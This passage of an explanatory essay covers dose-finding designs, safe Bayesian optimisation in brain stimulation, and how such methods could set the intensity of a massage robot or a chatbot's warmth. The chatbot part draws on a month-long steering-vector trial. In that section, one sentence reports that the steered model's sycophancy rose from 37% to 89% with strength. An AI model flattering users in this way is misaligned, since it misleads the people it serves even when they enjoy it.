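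The protocol argues, too optimistically, that it is reasonable to assume escalation is safe for a patient who has shown no toxicity. A patient with a 20% risk of toxicity at the current dose gets through one cycle without it 80% of the time, and the next dose may be riskier.

*Comparing intrapatient dose escalation to other dose-finding designs* (2021) tested the idea in simulations. When the highest dose was the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) and toxicity was low, raising the dose within patients before switching to the 3+3 rule was more accurate than the other designs and needed fewer patients. When the MTD was lower, the same design gave more doses above the MTD and more often recommended a dose that was too high. Switching to continual reassessment instead of the 3+3 rule helped, because that method lowers the dose faster. A review cited in the same abstract found that only 12 of 161 rule-based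 trials from 2012 to 2014 used an accelerated design of this kind.

The massage company could raise each customer's pressure by one level per visit until the customer first stops, then go back down one level. This works very well if each customer's limit is fixed. Half the customers never stop, even at level 5, and the other half stop once and then get the right level.

If every customer has the same risk, the same procedure mostly measures luck. About 48% of customers would reach level 5 with a clean record, and half of them would stop there. Another 32% would stop at level 3 or below and get a weaker massage than the others.

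### Combining group data with personal data

Escalation within one person also complicates the group estimate, because only people who tolerated the lower levels try the higher ones. Suppose 100 customers move up the levels together and each person's limit is fixed. Ten have dropped out by the end of level 2, so 90 try level 3 and ten of those stop, which is 11%. Among newcomers, 20% would stop at level 3, because they would include people with lower limits. At level 4, ten of 80 stop, or 12.5%, and at level 5, 20 of 70 stop, or 29%. A company that treated every visit as a new customer's would conclude that level 4 is the MTD, even though that level would make 30% of newcomers stop.

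Fang and Yin (2026), in *Patient Retreat in Dose Escalation for Phase I Clinical Trials*, point out that earlier designs made this mistake by treating a patient's results at different doses as independent. Their own scheme, PRIDE, is for rare diseases, where every patient has to supply as much information as possible. One trial for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for example, enrolled only 16 people. With 12 patients in cohorts of three, an ordinary trial that may not skip levels runs out of people at level 4. PRIDE lets a patient who has had no harm event try a higher dose after a break, up to three doses in all. It links the results with the model

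log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = β + *W*

Here *p* is one person's chance of a harm event at one level, β depends only on the level, and *W* depends only on the person. A sensitive person has a high *W*, which raises their risk at every level. The model also estimates how widely *W* varies between people. When it hardly varies, the group's results are the best guide to each person, but a person's own results should count for more as the variation grows.

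In simulations, PRIDE found the maximum tolerated dose more accurately than existing methods and needed fewer patients. Fang and Yin also describe a version that can move people down to doses they skipped. This version treats the results from those lower doses separately, because someone who has tolerated a high dose may be unusually tolerant.

Fang and Yin use *W* to improve the estimate for the group, but a company could use the same model to personalise the level. Suppose *W* is 2 for a third of customers, 0 for a third and −2 for the rest, and that the stop rates from the earlier examples apply to the middle third. Bayes' rule then gives these estimates for one customer:

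| Pressure level | Sensitive (*W* = 2) | Typical (*W* = 0) | Tolerant (*W* = −2) | Estimate for a new customer | After a stop in the first massage, at level 2 | After five trouble-free massages at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 5% | 1% | 11% | 23% | 3% |
| 2 | 45% | 10% | 1% | 19% | 38% | 6% |
| 3 | 65% | 20% | 3% | 29% | 55% | 12% |
| 4 | 76% | 30% | 5% | 37% | 66% | 17% |
| 5 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% | 79% | 29% |

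With a 20% target, a new customer should start no higher than level 2. After five good massages at level 2, the estimates for levels 3 and 4 are both below 20%, so the company can try level 3 next and perhaps level 4 later. If the customer stops the first massage, the estimate for even level 1 is slightly over the target. The company should use level 1 at most, and only if the customer wants to continue.

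One stop has such a large effect here because the example assumes that customers differ a lot. If they were nearly alike, a single stop would barely change the estimates. The company therefore needs data from returning customers before it can decide how strongly the robot should react to one person's complaint.

### What patients preferred in a brain stimulation study

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and doctors then adjust the strength, frequency and pulse length of the current for each patient. Some effects appear within minutes, so a doctor can try many settings on one person. This makes it one of the closest medical parallels to a system that learns what intensity each person wants.

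In *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson’s disease*, Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021) studied two patients with stiff muscles. A motorised handle turned each patient's forearm and measured its resistance. On the first visit, the researchers planned to test every frequency from 10 to 185 Hz in steps of 5. If a frequency caused uncomfortable side effects, the clinician halted it and the researchers tested no higher ones. This capped one patient at 155 Hz, while the other tolerated the whole range.

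On the second visit, the patients tried four preset frequencies, then eight that a Bayesian optimiser chose within the limits from the first visit. After each new frequency, they said whether they preferred it to the previous one, considering both symptoms and side effects.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency previously set by doctors | 125 Hz | 150 Hz |
| Highest frequency tolerated or tested | 155 Hz | 185 Hz |
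| Frequency with the least stiffness | 155 Hz | 185 Hz |
| Frequency the patient liked best, by the model's estimate | 70 Hz | 89 Hz |

Stiffness was lowest at the highest frequency each patient tolerated or tried, but both patients preferred about half that frequency, which gave them around 80% of the benefit. Louie and colleagues suggest that stronger stimulation has subtle side effects, such as changes in mood or speech, that patients notice but the handle can't measure. An optimiser that minimised only stiffness would have given both patients a setting they liked less.

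With only two patients and 11 comparisons each, the study can't show where patients in general prefer to be. It also doesn't show that an algorithm can find the limit safely, because a clinician found it. On the first visit, the frequencies came in a shuffled order, so a patient could get an uncomfortable one before trying the milder ones just below it, whereas a dose-finding trial would have started low. Louie and colleagues also report that evenly spaced frequencies did about as well as the optimiser when there was only one setting to adjust.

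### Letting an algorithm find the limit

*Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* reports on 15 patients, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor. A smartwatch measured the tremor, and an optimiser changed the settings. When a clinician set the maximum current beforehand, the search took an average of 15.1 settings. When the algorithm had to find the tolerable range itself, the average was 17.7, and the number varied much more. Tremor at the best automatic settings was statistically comparable to tremor at the settings doctors had chosen earlier. Finding a personal limit therefore took only two or three extra settings on average, which is encouraging for systems that can measure a strong effect quickly.

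In *SAFE-OPT*, Cole, Connolly and colleagues (2024) tested whether an algorithm can find limits that differ between individuals. (SAFE-OPT is a different algorithm from SafeOpt.) They stimulated several points in rats' brains. Too strong a current makes the rats worse at a spatial memory task, and the threshold differs from rat to rat. *Characterizing the memory deficits from asynchronous distributed hippocampal stimulation*, a thesis about similar stimulation, also fitted a separate curve of memory against voltage for each rat.

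Cole and colleagues first used data from one group of rats to build a simulation and choose the best version of SAFE-OPT. They then ran it on new rats, alongside an ordinary optimiser with no safety limit. SAFE-OPT found the highest current that didn't harm each rat's memory, needed about as many trials as the ordinary optimiser and never chose a current above the rat's threshold. The massage company could similarly use early customers' data to design the search and each new customer's reactions to set that customer's limit. However, Cole and colleagues could define harm as a drop in a test score, while the company has to rely mostly on what customers report.

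The longest search on one person tested the StageOpt algorithm on spinal cord stimulation, and Sui and colleagues found no unsafe settings. A patient paralysed in all four limbs practised gripping over ten weeks while an array of 32 electrodes stimulated the spinal cord. After 300 to 400 trials, the doctors were confident that the algorithm had mapped all the safe patterns, and after about 400 it had found a better pattern than their own best.

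StageOpt chose only which electrodes to use. The researchers set the strength and frequency by trying every combination within a narrow range. The test shows that a long search on one person can stay safe, but it gives little evidence about whether StageOpt can find the right stimulation strength.

Searching over many settings also gives researchers a reason to relax the safety rule. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) introduced HdSafeBO for problems with hundreds or thousands of settings, including stimulation that makes a person's muscles move. In one of the paper's simulations, with 1,000 settings, SafeOpt couldn't expand beyond its starting points.

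HdSafeBO requires only that each trial has at least a certain probability of being safe, which the designers choose. If they choose a probability below 50%, the algorithm can try settings that are more likely to be unsafe than safe. It searches close to the best safe setting so far and narrows the search after repeated failures, which include unsafe trials. Wei and colleagues report that it achieved a high rate of safe trials in simulations and also worked in real experiments on human movement.

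Even if the risk of each trial is limited, it adds up over a search, and in a personal search one person bears all of it. If each trial has a 95% chance of being safe, a search as long as StageOpt's could include about 28 unsafe trials.

### What if the person barely notices the difference?

Tremor and stiffness respond strongly to stimulation, but many preferences are much weaker. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, 2025) examines whether Bayesian optimisation still works when the effect is small compared with the noise. The paper compares the two using the *effect size*, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of repeated measurements. In the earlier duel example, the customer liked level 2 half a point more than level 3, and the random error was one point, so the effect size was 0.5.

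Dastin-van Rijn and Widge found 42 studies of drugs or stimulation that reported enough data to calculate the effect within individuals. The average effect size was 0.42, and it was below 0.2 in about a third of the studies. In one study, brain stimulation sped up people's reactions, with an effect size of only 0.185, although the result was highly significant. Typical effects may be smaller than the average suggests, because the review included only statistically significant results and used the largest when a study reported several measurements of the same outcome.

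An effect can be real and still almost invisible in any single trial. The table shows how often one trial at the better of two levels would get the higher score, and how many trials at each level it takes to detect the difference by the usual standards:

| Effect size | Chance that the better level gets the higher score | Trials needed at each level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | about 1,570 |
| 0.3 | 58% | about 175 |
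| 0.5 | 64% | about 63 |
| 1 | 76% | about 16 |

Even with an effect size of 0.5, it would take more than two years of weekly visits to find out which of two levels a customer preferred. An optimiser can learn this faster by combining evidence from neighbouring levels, but its data are just as noisy.

### Why standard optimisers drift to the edges

Dastin-van Rijn and Widge simulated patients whose response depended on the strength and pulse length of the current. They drew 20 random response surfaces for each effect size from 0.1 to 0.6. Each surface had a safety boundary, and the benefit fell to zero at that boundary and without stimulation. Five versions of Bayesian optimisation each had eight sessions of 150 trials to find the best setting. The researchers scored the final choice by the share of the greatest possible benefit it achieved.

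For effect sizes above 0.3, all five versions scored over 80%. At 0.2, the best version scored 70%. At 0.1, the best version scored only 22% after 1,200 trials on one simulated patient. Only two versions did better than choosing settings at random at that size.

The optimisers were spending too many trials at the edges of the range. In the massage example, suppose a customer has rated each of the five levels once, with a random error of one point, and the company uses the Gaussian process from the section on safe optimisation. The model's standard deviation is 0.60 for levels 2, 3 and 4, but 0.76 for levels 1 and 5, because the end levels have neighbours on only one side whose ratings help to predict them. An algorithm that tries the most uncertain level will therefore keep choosing the weakest and the strongest.

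When the differences in liking are large, the predicted scores soon pull the search back towards the middle, but when the differences are small, the choice depends mostly on uncertainty. More data makes the imbalance worse because uncertainty falls faster in the middle than at the edges. Adding more settings also makes it worse.

This is a serious problem for a system that learns how much people want. The weakest level is often useless and the strongest is the most likely to hurt, so an optimiser that can't detect a weak preference will keep returning to those two levels, where most customers have least to gain. In the simulations, the optimisers knew the true safety boundary and stayed within it, but they often tested settings right on it. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge warn that testing those settings could cause unpleasant effects in real patients.

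### Keeping the search away from the edges

The researchers change the model in two ways. They use a different kernel, the *iterated Brownian bridge*, which sets the uncertainty to zero at the edges, so the optimiser gains no information by testing there. They also stretch the range mathematically so that a curved safety boundary becomes one of its edges. With both changes, the best score for an effect size of 0.1 rose from 22% to 70%. For the first session alone, the best score averaged across effect sizes rose from 7% to 65%.

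The simulation set-up probably explains part of this improvement. The new kernel fixes both the predicted benefit and the uncertainty at the edges, and the benefit there was zero in these simulations, so the optimiser started with some correct answers. Testing at the edges may also not account for the standard optimisers' whole failure, because the share of trials there explained only 17% of the variation in their scores.

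Dastin-van Rijn and Widge acknowledge that the new kernel can't find a best setting that lies at either end of the range. A customer who likes the gentlest massage best would never get it. The company could fix this by extending the range down to "no massage", but it can't do the same for a customer who likes the strongest safe pressure, because the range would then go past the safety limit.

In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues (2025) later tried the approach on live rats and dealt with this flaw by adjusting the model so that it could also find a best setting at the edge. The optimiser changed the strength of the current while each rat did a task that required switching between two rules. After 775 trials per rat, it had found a current that shortened reaction times in all six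 animals, but the improvement was about the same as with the best standard settings from earlier work. The experiment showed that personal optimisation can work despite noisy reactions, but it gave little evidence that the rats needed personal settings.

### When a faint preference is worth learning

A rat can do 775 trials in five days, but few people could or would do that many. *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods* (Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues, 2023) describes how doctors adjust brain stimulation for mental illness using patients' noisy reports of how they feel, with weeks between changes. It proposes optimising an objective measure of the brain's response instead, which could cut the time needed to test a setting to seconds or minutes.

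This makes the search feasible, but the quick measure may not match what the person wants. Stiffness was easy to measure in Louie and colleagues' patients, but it pointed to frequencies about twice as high as those the patients preferred. A massage company that measured muscle tension instead of asking for ratings could make the same mistake. The company should at least check the result with a few direct comparisons before making it the customer's usual setting.

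The number of trials is less of an obstacle for a chatbot, because a regular user may read 1,200 replies in a few months. But most users won't rate every reply, and constantly changing the tone to learn a slight preference could annoy them more than a tone that is slightly wrong. The company could pool ratings from many users to find a good starting level, then change it for an individual user only if that user asks or reacts clearly.

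Weak preferences also matter less to the person who has them. If a massage customer's ratings hardly differ between levels 2 and 3, the company gains almost nothing by finding out which is better. It can choose level 2, where half as many customers stop the robot.

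## What if the harm comes late, or the experiment changes what people want?

Every method so far depends on harm showing up soon after a person tries a level. Phase I cancer trials traditionally count harms only during the first cycle of treatment, which usually lasts 28 days. Chemotherapy tends to cause its worst side effects early, but those of newer drugs often take longer to appear. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* cites data on 576 melanoma patients who took the immune drug nivolumab. The median time until a side effect appeared ranged from 5 weeks for the skin to 15 weeks for the kidneys. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 36 phase I trials in which 57% of severe side effects came after the first cycle.

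A massage robot could cause late harm too. A pressure that feels fine on the day might strain a customer's shoulder over four weekly visits. Suppose the company also counts any strain within four weeks as a harm event. Testing 30 customers in cohorts of three, with a four-week wait after each cohort, would take 40 weeks.

If the company counts every customer who is fine so far as safe, it underestimates the harm rate because it misses later strains. If it counts only finished results, it overestimates the rate, because a strain counts as finished as soon as it happens, while a customer without one takes four weeks to finish. Suppose ten customers start at level 3, and after two weeks one of them has a strained shoulder. That strain is the only finished result, so the estimated harm rate is 100%.

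### Counting a quarter of a person

*Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities* (Cheung and Chappell, 2000) proposed a *time-to-event* version of continual reassessment, the method that re-estimates the harm rate at every level from all the results so far. New people can join while researchers are still following earlier ones. Anyone not harmed so far counts in proportion to the follow-up time they have completed, so a customer who has gone one of four weeks without harm counts as a quarter of an observation. A customer who has been harmed counts in full, whenever the harm happened.

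The fraction enters the calculation of how probable the results are. If *p* is the harm rate at a level over the full four weeks, a customer who has had a harm event contributes *p*, and a customer who has had none so far contributes

1 − *w* × *p*

where *w* is the share of the four weeks completed. If harm is equally likely at any time in the four weeks, the chance of harm in the first week is *p*/4, so the chance of getting through that week is 1 − *p*/4.

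In the earlier example of continual reassessment, nobody stopped at levels 1 and 2, one of three customers stopped at level 3, and three more then tried level 3. Suppose the company has followed the first nine customers for the full four weeks, and the latest three have had no harm so far. With the same skeleton and the same three powers, the next step depends on how long the latest three have been under observation:

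| Weeks completed by the latest three | Each counts as | Estimate for level 3 | Estimate for level 4 | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 19.5% | 28.2% | 3 |
| 1 | ¼ | 18.3% | 26.9% | 3 |
| 2 | ½ | 17.1% | 25.4% | 3 |
| 3 | ¾ | 15.8% | 23.9% | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 14.5% | 22.4% | 4 |

The company can go up a week early, and new customers can join at level 3 in the meantime.

The time savings are larger when harm takes longer to appear. In Cheung and Chappell's simulations, the new version was about as accurate and safe as the original, and it shortened a trial of up to 12 years to between two and four years. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Yin, Mander and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs a real pancreatic cancer trial that took 75 weeks. Waiting for every patient to finish would have taken 162 weeks.

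### What the fraction assumes

A quarter of the follow-up period should count as a quarter of an observation only if harm is equally likely throughout. If strains appear only in the third and fourth weeks, two weeks without a strain are no evidence of safety, but the company would count them as half an observation. If nearly all strains appear in the first few days, counting two such weeks as half is too cautious.

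Designers who know when harm tends to appear can weight incomplete observations accordingly. If a tenth of all strains appear in the first week, a customer who completes that week without one should count as a tenth of an observation. But trials rarely produce enough harm events to check the assumed timing. Yin and colleagues found that 33 of 61 trials using the method assumed harm was equally likely at any time, while nine used something else. Of the 61 trials, 35 didn't report when their harm events happened.

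A wrong assumption about when harm appears does more damage when people join quickly. A chatbot company could give a new level of warmth to 1,000 users in one day. With a 28-day follow-up period, each user who is fine after a day counts as 1/28 of an observation, so together they count about as much as 36 people followed for the full period. If the harm takes three weeks to develop, these users provide no evidence about it, yet the model would probably raise the level.

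A minimum waiting time limits the problem of late harm. The pancreatic cancer trial required two patients to complete nine weeks at a level before anyone went higher. Even so, Yin and colleagues found that the fifth patient got the second level when only one patient had finished the nine weeks. A design can also estimate a separate chance of harm for each cycle, among people who have had none so far. Barnett and colleagues compared eight methods in simulations, and the two best overall were a design of this kind and a modified version of Cheung and Chappell's.

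A longer period also includes more harm that the level didn't cause. Few people strain a shoulder on any given day, but over four weeks some will, for example while gardening. If 10% of customers would have had shoulder trouble anyway, they account for about half of the company's 20% target. To measure that background rate, the company would need a comparison group without massages, which phase I dose-finding trials don't usually have.

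### Five strengths of warmth for four weeks

Late effects of a chatbot are harder to define than a strained shoulder. Kirk and colleagues ran the most useful experiment, in which each person used a chatbot set to one of five fixed levels of warmth for a month. They set the level with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to a language model's internal calculations to push its answers in one direction. Multiplying the vector by a larger number makes the effect stronger.

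They trained the vector to make Llama-3.1-70B more "relationship-seeking", which covers humour, claims of feelings and lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user. The five strengths were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual, and negative strengths make it colder and more formal. In a separate test with 297 people, perceived warmth rose linearly with strength.

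A steering vector also keeps the dose steady. When simulated users asked for a different tone mid-conversation, models that got their tone from written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, even at steering strengths beyond those in the trial.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to the five strengths and asked them to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics and half debated government policy. About 90% completed the final session. In a second trial, 1,506 other people talked to the chatbot once and answered questions a month later.

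The results separate *liking*, the pleasure of an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The distinction comes from addiction research. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe their theory that drugs can make the brain's system for wanting more sensitive in some people without making the drug any more pleasant. Kirk and colleagues measured liking after every conversation and used several measures of attachment as signs of wanting. Both peaked at a strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. The table compares the two positive strengths ("warm") with the two negative ones ("cold"), on scales from 0 to 100:

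| What participants rated | Warm minus cold, average over the month | What changed during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap fell from 11 points to 4 by session 20 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Stable |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell everywhere, faster for warm chatbots |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose everywhere, faster for warm chatbots |
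| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship later | +5.8 (at the end, allowing for earlier answers) | No clear effect after a single session |

About half of the narrowing in the first row came from people tiring of the warm chatbots, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. The other half came from people getting used to the cold ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19.

A month of warm conversations had no discernible effect on psychosocial health. The 95% interval for the difference in emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, and for social health from −0.02 to 0.10. These intervals rule out a large average benefit or harm, but not serious harm to a few people.

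Participants could press a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, but they used it only to report technical problems. A dose-finding trial that counted button presses as harm would have recorded none at any strength. BOIN would then have raised the strength to the highest setting, which people liked less than the moderate one. In automated tests, the model's sycophancy rose steadily with the strength, from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. A company needs to measure that kind of harm directly, because users may enjoy it.

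### How many people wanted it more and liked it less?

Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each participant, using sadness at the end of the week as the measure of wanting:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They regard the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. This figure is easy to overread because people were sorted only by the direction of each trend, however small the change. If two coin tosses had decided each person's trends, 25% would have landed in this group. Liking fell for 41% of people and wanting rose for 68%, so if the two were unrelated, 28% would have landed there. The actual figure is lower, which means liking and wanting tended to move together.

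The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. The researchers express it as a *number needed to harm*, which is how many people must be exposed for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

This number was 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points (roughly 25% of people in the warm groups and 21% in the cold groups). Its match with the 23% above is a coincidence. The number was 11 for personal conversations with a warm chatbot compared with political conversations with a cold one.

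These numbers are uncertain. Judging by the reported significance level, the 95% interval for the first one would run from no effect to about one extra person in 12. Detecting a difference of 4.3 points by the usual standards takes about 1,500 people per group, and the study had about 800. A phase I trial with 30 participants would be far too small to detect it.

The measure of wanting is also limited. It is a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and scores rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Some may have been sad to lose a paid daily task they enjoyed, but that can't easily explain why the warm groups were sadder, since the pay was the same.

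A second measure used behavior rather than reported feelings. At the end, participants could leave or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high as in a separate single-session trial, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials. Goodbyes were most common at the moderate strength but also fairly common at the coldest, so warm and cold chatbots didn't differ clearly overall. At the coldest strength, 15.8% of participants felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% at the others. So the lowest level isn't necessarily the kindest, though monotonicity would require it to be.

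Calling any of this addiction would go too far. Dolan's *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of chatbots and robots, which found that none of the studies established true attachment or a behavioural addiction. Attachment in the strict sense includes turning to someone for safety, using them as a base for exploring the world, and feeling distress at separation. Problematic use means losing control, neglecting other priorities or carrying on despite harm, which is much more serious than feeling sad on a Friday.

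### What other long studies found

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, also ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. They varied the conversation topic and whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. None of these conditions significantly changed loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. These results suggest that effects on the average user over a month are small. They are compatible with the results of Kirk and colleagues, who varied warmth itself and also found no change in loneliness.

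*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared using an AI companion for at least ten minutes a day with playing word games for the same amount of time, over 21 days. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than the companion four weeks later. People can keep returning to something harmless, so a company that treated every return visit as a warning would raise false alarms.

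*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found worse outcomes over about 12 months. It surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, but only 439 of them answered the second survey at the end of that period. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. But users decided for themselves whether to continue, and people whose friendships were already fading may have turned to the chatbot more.

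### Why a first session gives the wrong answer

A company that tests warmth in a single session measures the 11-point advantage, not the 4-point one. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the gap would have closed around session 32, though nobody measured that far. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train chatbots on preferences from single interactions, which favours whatever is most appealing at first. The duels and ratings in earlier sections have the same weakness if the system collects them only at the start.

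The level a person tries may also change which level they like best. The chatbot study supports this only indirectly. A month with a warm chatbot made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. But each participant used only one strength and nobody chose between strengths at the end, so we don't know which strength any individual liked best.

A search can change the preference it is meant to measure. Suppose the massage robot has a continuous dial and the customer's ideal point starts at level 2. Each massage moves the ideal point a fifth of the way towards the pressure just given. To find out whether the customer would like more, the robot always tries one level above the current ideal point, so each massage raises the ideal point by 0.2. After ten massages it is at level 4, where 30% of customers stop, even though the customer answered honestly every time and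 the robot followed the answers correctly.

A separate limit at level 3 would prevent the overshoot, but the ideal point would still drift up towards 3. The robot could avoid most of this drift by trying a lower level as often as a higher one. Preferences can also drift downwards, as in the chatbot study, where repeated use made the warm versions less appealing.

### Longer tests

The simplest remedy is to test for longer, using partial follow-up to save time. This works if the company can define the harm it is looking for. A strained shoulder is easy to recognise, but addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis, according to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use. The company would have to set its own definition before the trial, such as having tried and failed to cut down.

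Long studies also lose people. *Living with AI Companions* lost 63% of its participants in a year, and those who left may have been doing better or worse than those who stayed. The fractions in the time-to-event method don't correct for this, because they are calculated as if people who leave early were no different from those who stay.

Participants in a long study may also use other chatbots, but this problem seems manageable in a randomised trial. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, repeated its analyses accounting for participants' outside use. Four of 71 terms in the statistical models changed significance level, but no effect of an assigned condition crossed the usual 5% threshold.

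### Breaks

During a break, the company can see whether people return to a level without being asked. The companion trial checked this with its survey four weeks after the daily task ended. A break may also let habituation fade, so the company can see whether a customer who got tired of level 3 likes it again after a month away.

But taking away something users value can hurt them. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study in which some users grieved when an update changed their AI companion's personality. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, reports similar reactions in a study of 25 Replika users, some of whom gave up the relationship after an update or a technical fault. A drug trial can usually respond to harm by lowering the dose, but making a companion chatbot less warm may itself cause harm, at least if it happens suddenly. The company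 could reduce the warmth gradually, but no study described here has tested whether that helps.

### Measuring liking and wanting separately

The massage company needs to track both ratings and return visits, because customers may keep returning to a pressure they enjoy less and less. Ratings alone wouldn't show that they keep returning, and return visits alone would look like success. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* describes two ways to measure wanting: see how much work people will do to get something, or ask how much they want it right now. To use the first, the company could ask customers to fill in a tedious form to book the same pressure again.

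Both measures are ambiguous. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes that liking and wanting normally rise and fall together, so a person asked how much they want a massage may just be thinking about how pleasant it would be. The form measures behaviour, but a customer may fill it in because the massage helps their back. An increase in wanting is a problem only if it brings no benefit or crowds out something better. Checking for this requires a third measure, of health or of how people spend their time, both of which change slowly. In the chatbot study, four weeks weren't enough to show any difference.

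### Models that let preferences drift

The last remedy is to build change into the model, so that a safe optimiser treats old ratings as weaker evidence than new ones. Suppose the correlation between a customer's scores falls by 5% for every week between them. If the customer gave level 2 a discomfort score of 3 ten weeks ago, the model from the section on safe optimisation now predicts 3.8, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Its upper bound is 7.0, above the limit of 6, so level 2 is no longer in the safe set. Without newer scores, the robot would need another way to establish that this familiar pressure is safe.

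Old ratings also can't show why a preference changed. A customer may have got used to the pressure, or may have had a bad month at work. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a useful way to separate the two, developed for people who make decisions with an algorithm's advice. It divides the effect of repeated exposure at time *t* into an immediate part and a habituation part:

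τₜ = δₜ + Δₜ

To apply this, the massage company could compare three randomly assigned groups in the fourth week:

| Weeks 1–3 | Week 4 | Average liking in week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Level 2 | 6.5 |
| Level 2 | Level 3 | 7.0 |
| Level 3 | Level 3 | 6.4 |

With these invented ratings, the immediate effect of level 3 is +0.5 and the total effect after four weeks is −0.1, so habituation accounts for −0.6. Based on a one-session test, we would have chosen level 3, but regular customers are slightly happier with level 2. A bad month at work would affect all three groups alike, so it would cancel out in the comparison. The comparison gives only an average effect, because no single customer can be in two groups. A robot that works with one person could alternate levels over several months, but the effects of one level might carry over to the next.

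Even a perfect model of drift would have tracked the invented customer's ideal point from level 2 to level 4 without flagging the change as a problem. The model can't determine whether the company should serve the preference the customer arrived with or the one that ten massages produced. The company could ask customers at the start how far they are willing to let their usual level move, and check with them before going past that limit.

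## What protects trial volunteers that users of an AI system may lack?

Drug trials use a dose-finding design to set the next dose level and a separate set of rules to cover who may take part, what they need to know beforehand and who can stop the trial. Most of these rules require researchers to make decisions before the first dose, when nobody has a result to defend yet, and to show those decisions to people outside the team.

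### What each rule prevents

Researchers begin by writing a *protocol*, a plan for running the trial. In *Enhancing quality and impact of early phase dose-finding clinical trial protocols*, Yap, Rekowski and colleagues (2023) recommend 32 protocol items written specifically for dose-finding trials. Yap and colleagues also ask researchers, in a companion guideline on reporting, to publish the harms at each dose and the interim results behind each dose decision, so that readers can check whether the team followed its plan. Without a protocol, the massage company could see too many stops at level 4 and only then decide that next-day pain doesn't count.

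Researchers also have to justify the starting dose in the protocol. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), healthy volunteers should start below the dose that researchers expect to have an effect on the body, unless there is a robust scientific case for a higher one. Researchers estimate that dose from animal and laboratory data and usually add a safety margin. They set a maximum dose in advance, so that a run of good results can't lead them to give doses in a range that nobody has assessed.

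Stopping rules set the level of harm at which dosing must end. The European Medicines Agency wants researchers to stop at once if one healthy volunteer has a serious reaction to the drug, or if two in the same cohort have severe ones. The team may not simply try the same dose again. These rules protect volunteers from researchers who have spent years on a drug and would like to dismiss the first bad reaction as chance.

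These rules are much stricter than the cancer designs in earlier sections, which accept a harm event in a fifth or a third of patients. The agency considers it inappropriate to search for the maximum tolerated dose in healthy volunteers. Massage customers are mostly healthy too, so the company's 20% target is defensible only because its harm event is a complaint or a day of pain. The company would need a separate rule that halts the trial after a single serious injury.

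Trials also leave a gap between the first volunteers. One person gets the new dose, and the others wait until the researchers have watched that person for a while. Suppose six people are due to get a new level, and the researchers cancel the other five doses if the first person comes to harm:

| Share of people whom the level harms | Expected number harmed if all six get it at once | Expected number harmed if one person goes first |
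|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.75 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The gap protects people well against a level that harms nearly everyone, but hardly at all against one that harms one person in five. It also works only if the harm appears before the gap ends.

A safety committee reviews the results before the trial moves on. The agency advises researchers to consider including outside experts, because otherwise the people who gain most from a successful trial may make every decision. Informed consent also protects volunteers by letting them refuse a risk that researchers and reviewers would have accepted for them.

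Trial protocols often fall short of these standards. In *Assessing the reporting quality of early phase dose-finding trial protocols*, Villacampa, Patel and colleagues (2023) checked 106 protocols, which adequately covered 65.1% of the applicable items, even counting partial answers. Only 9.4% of the protocols included the consent materials.

### Six volunteers in one hour

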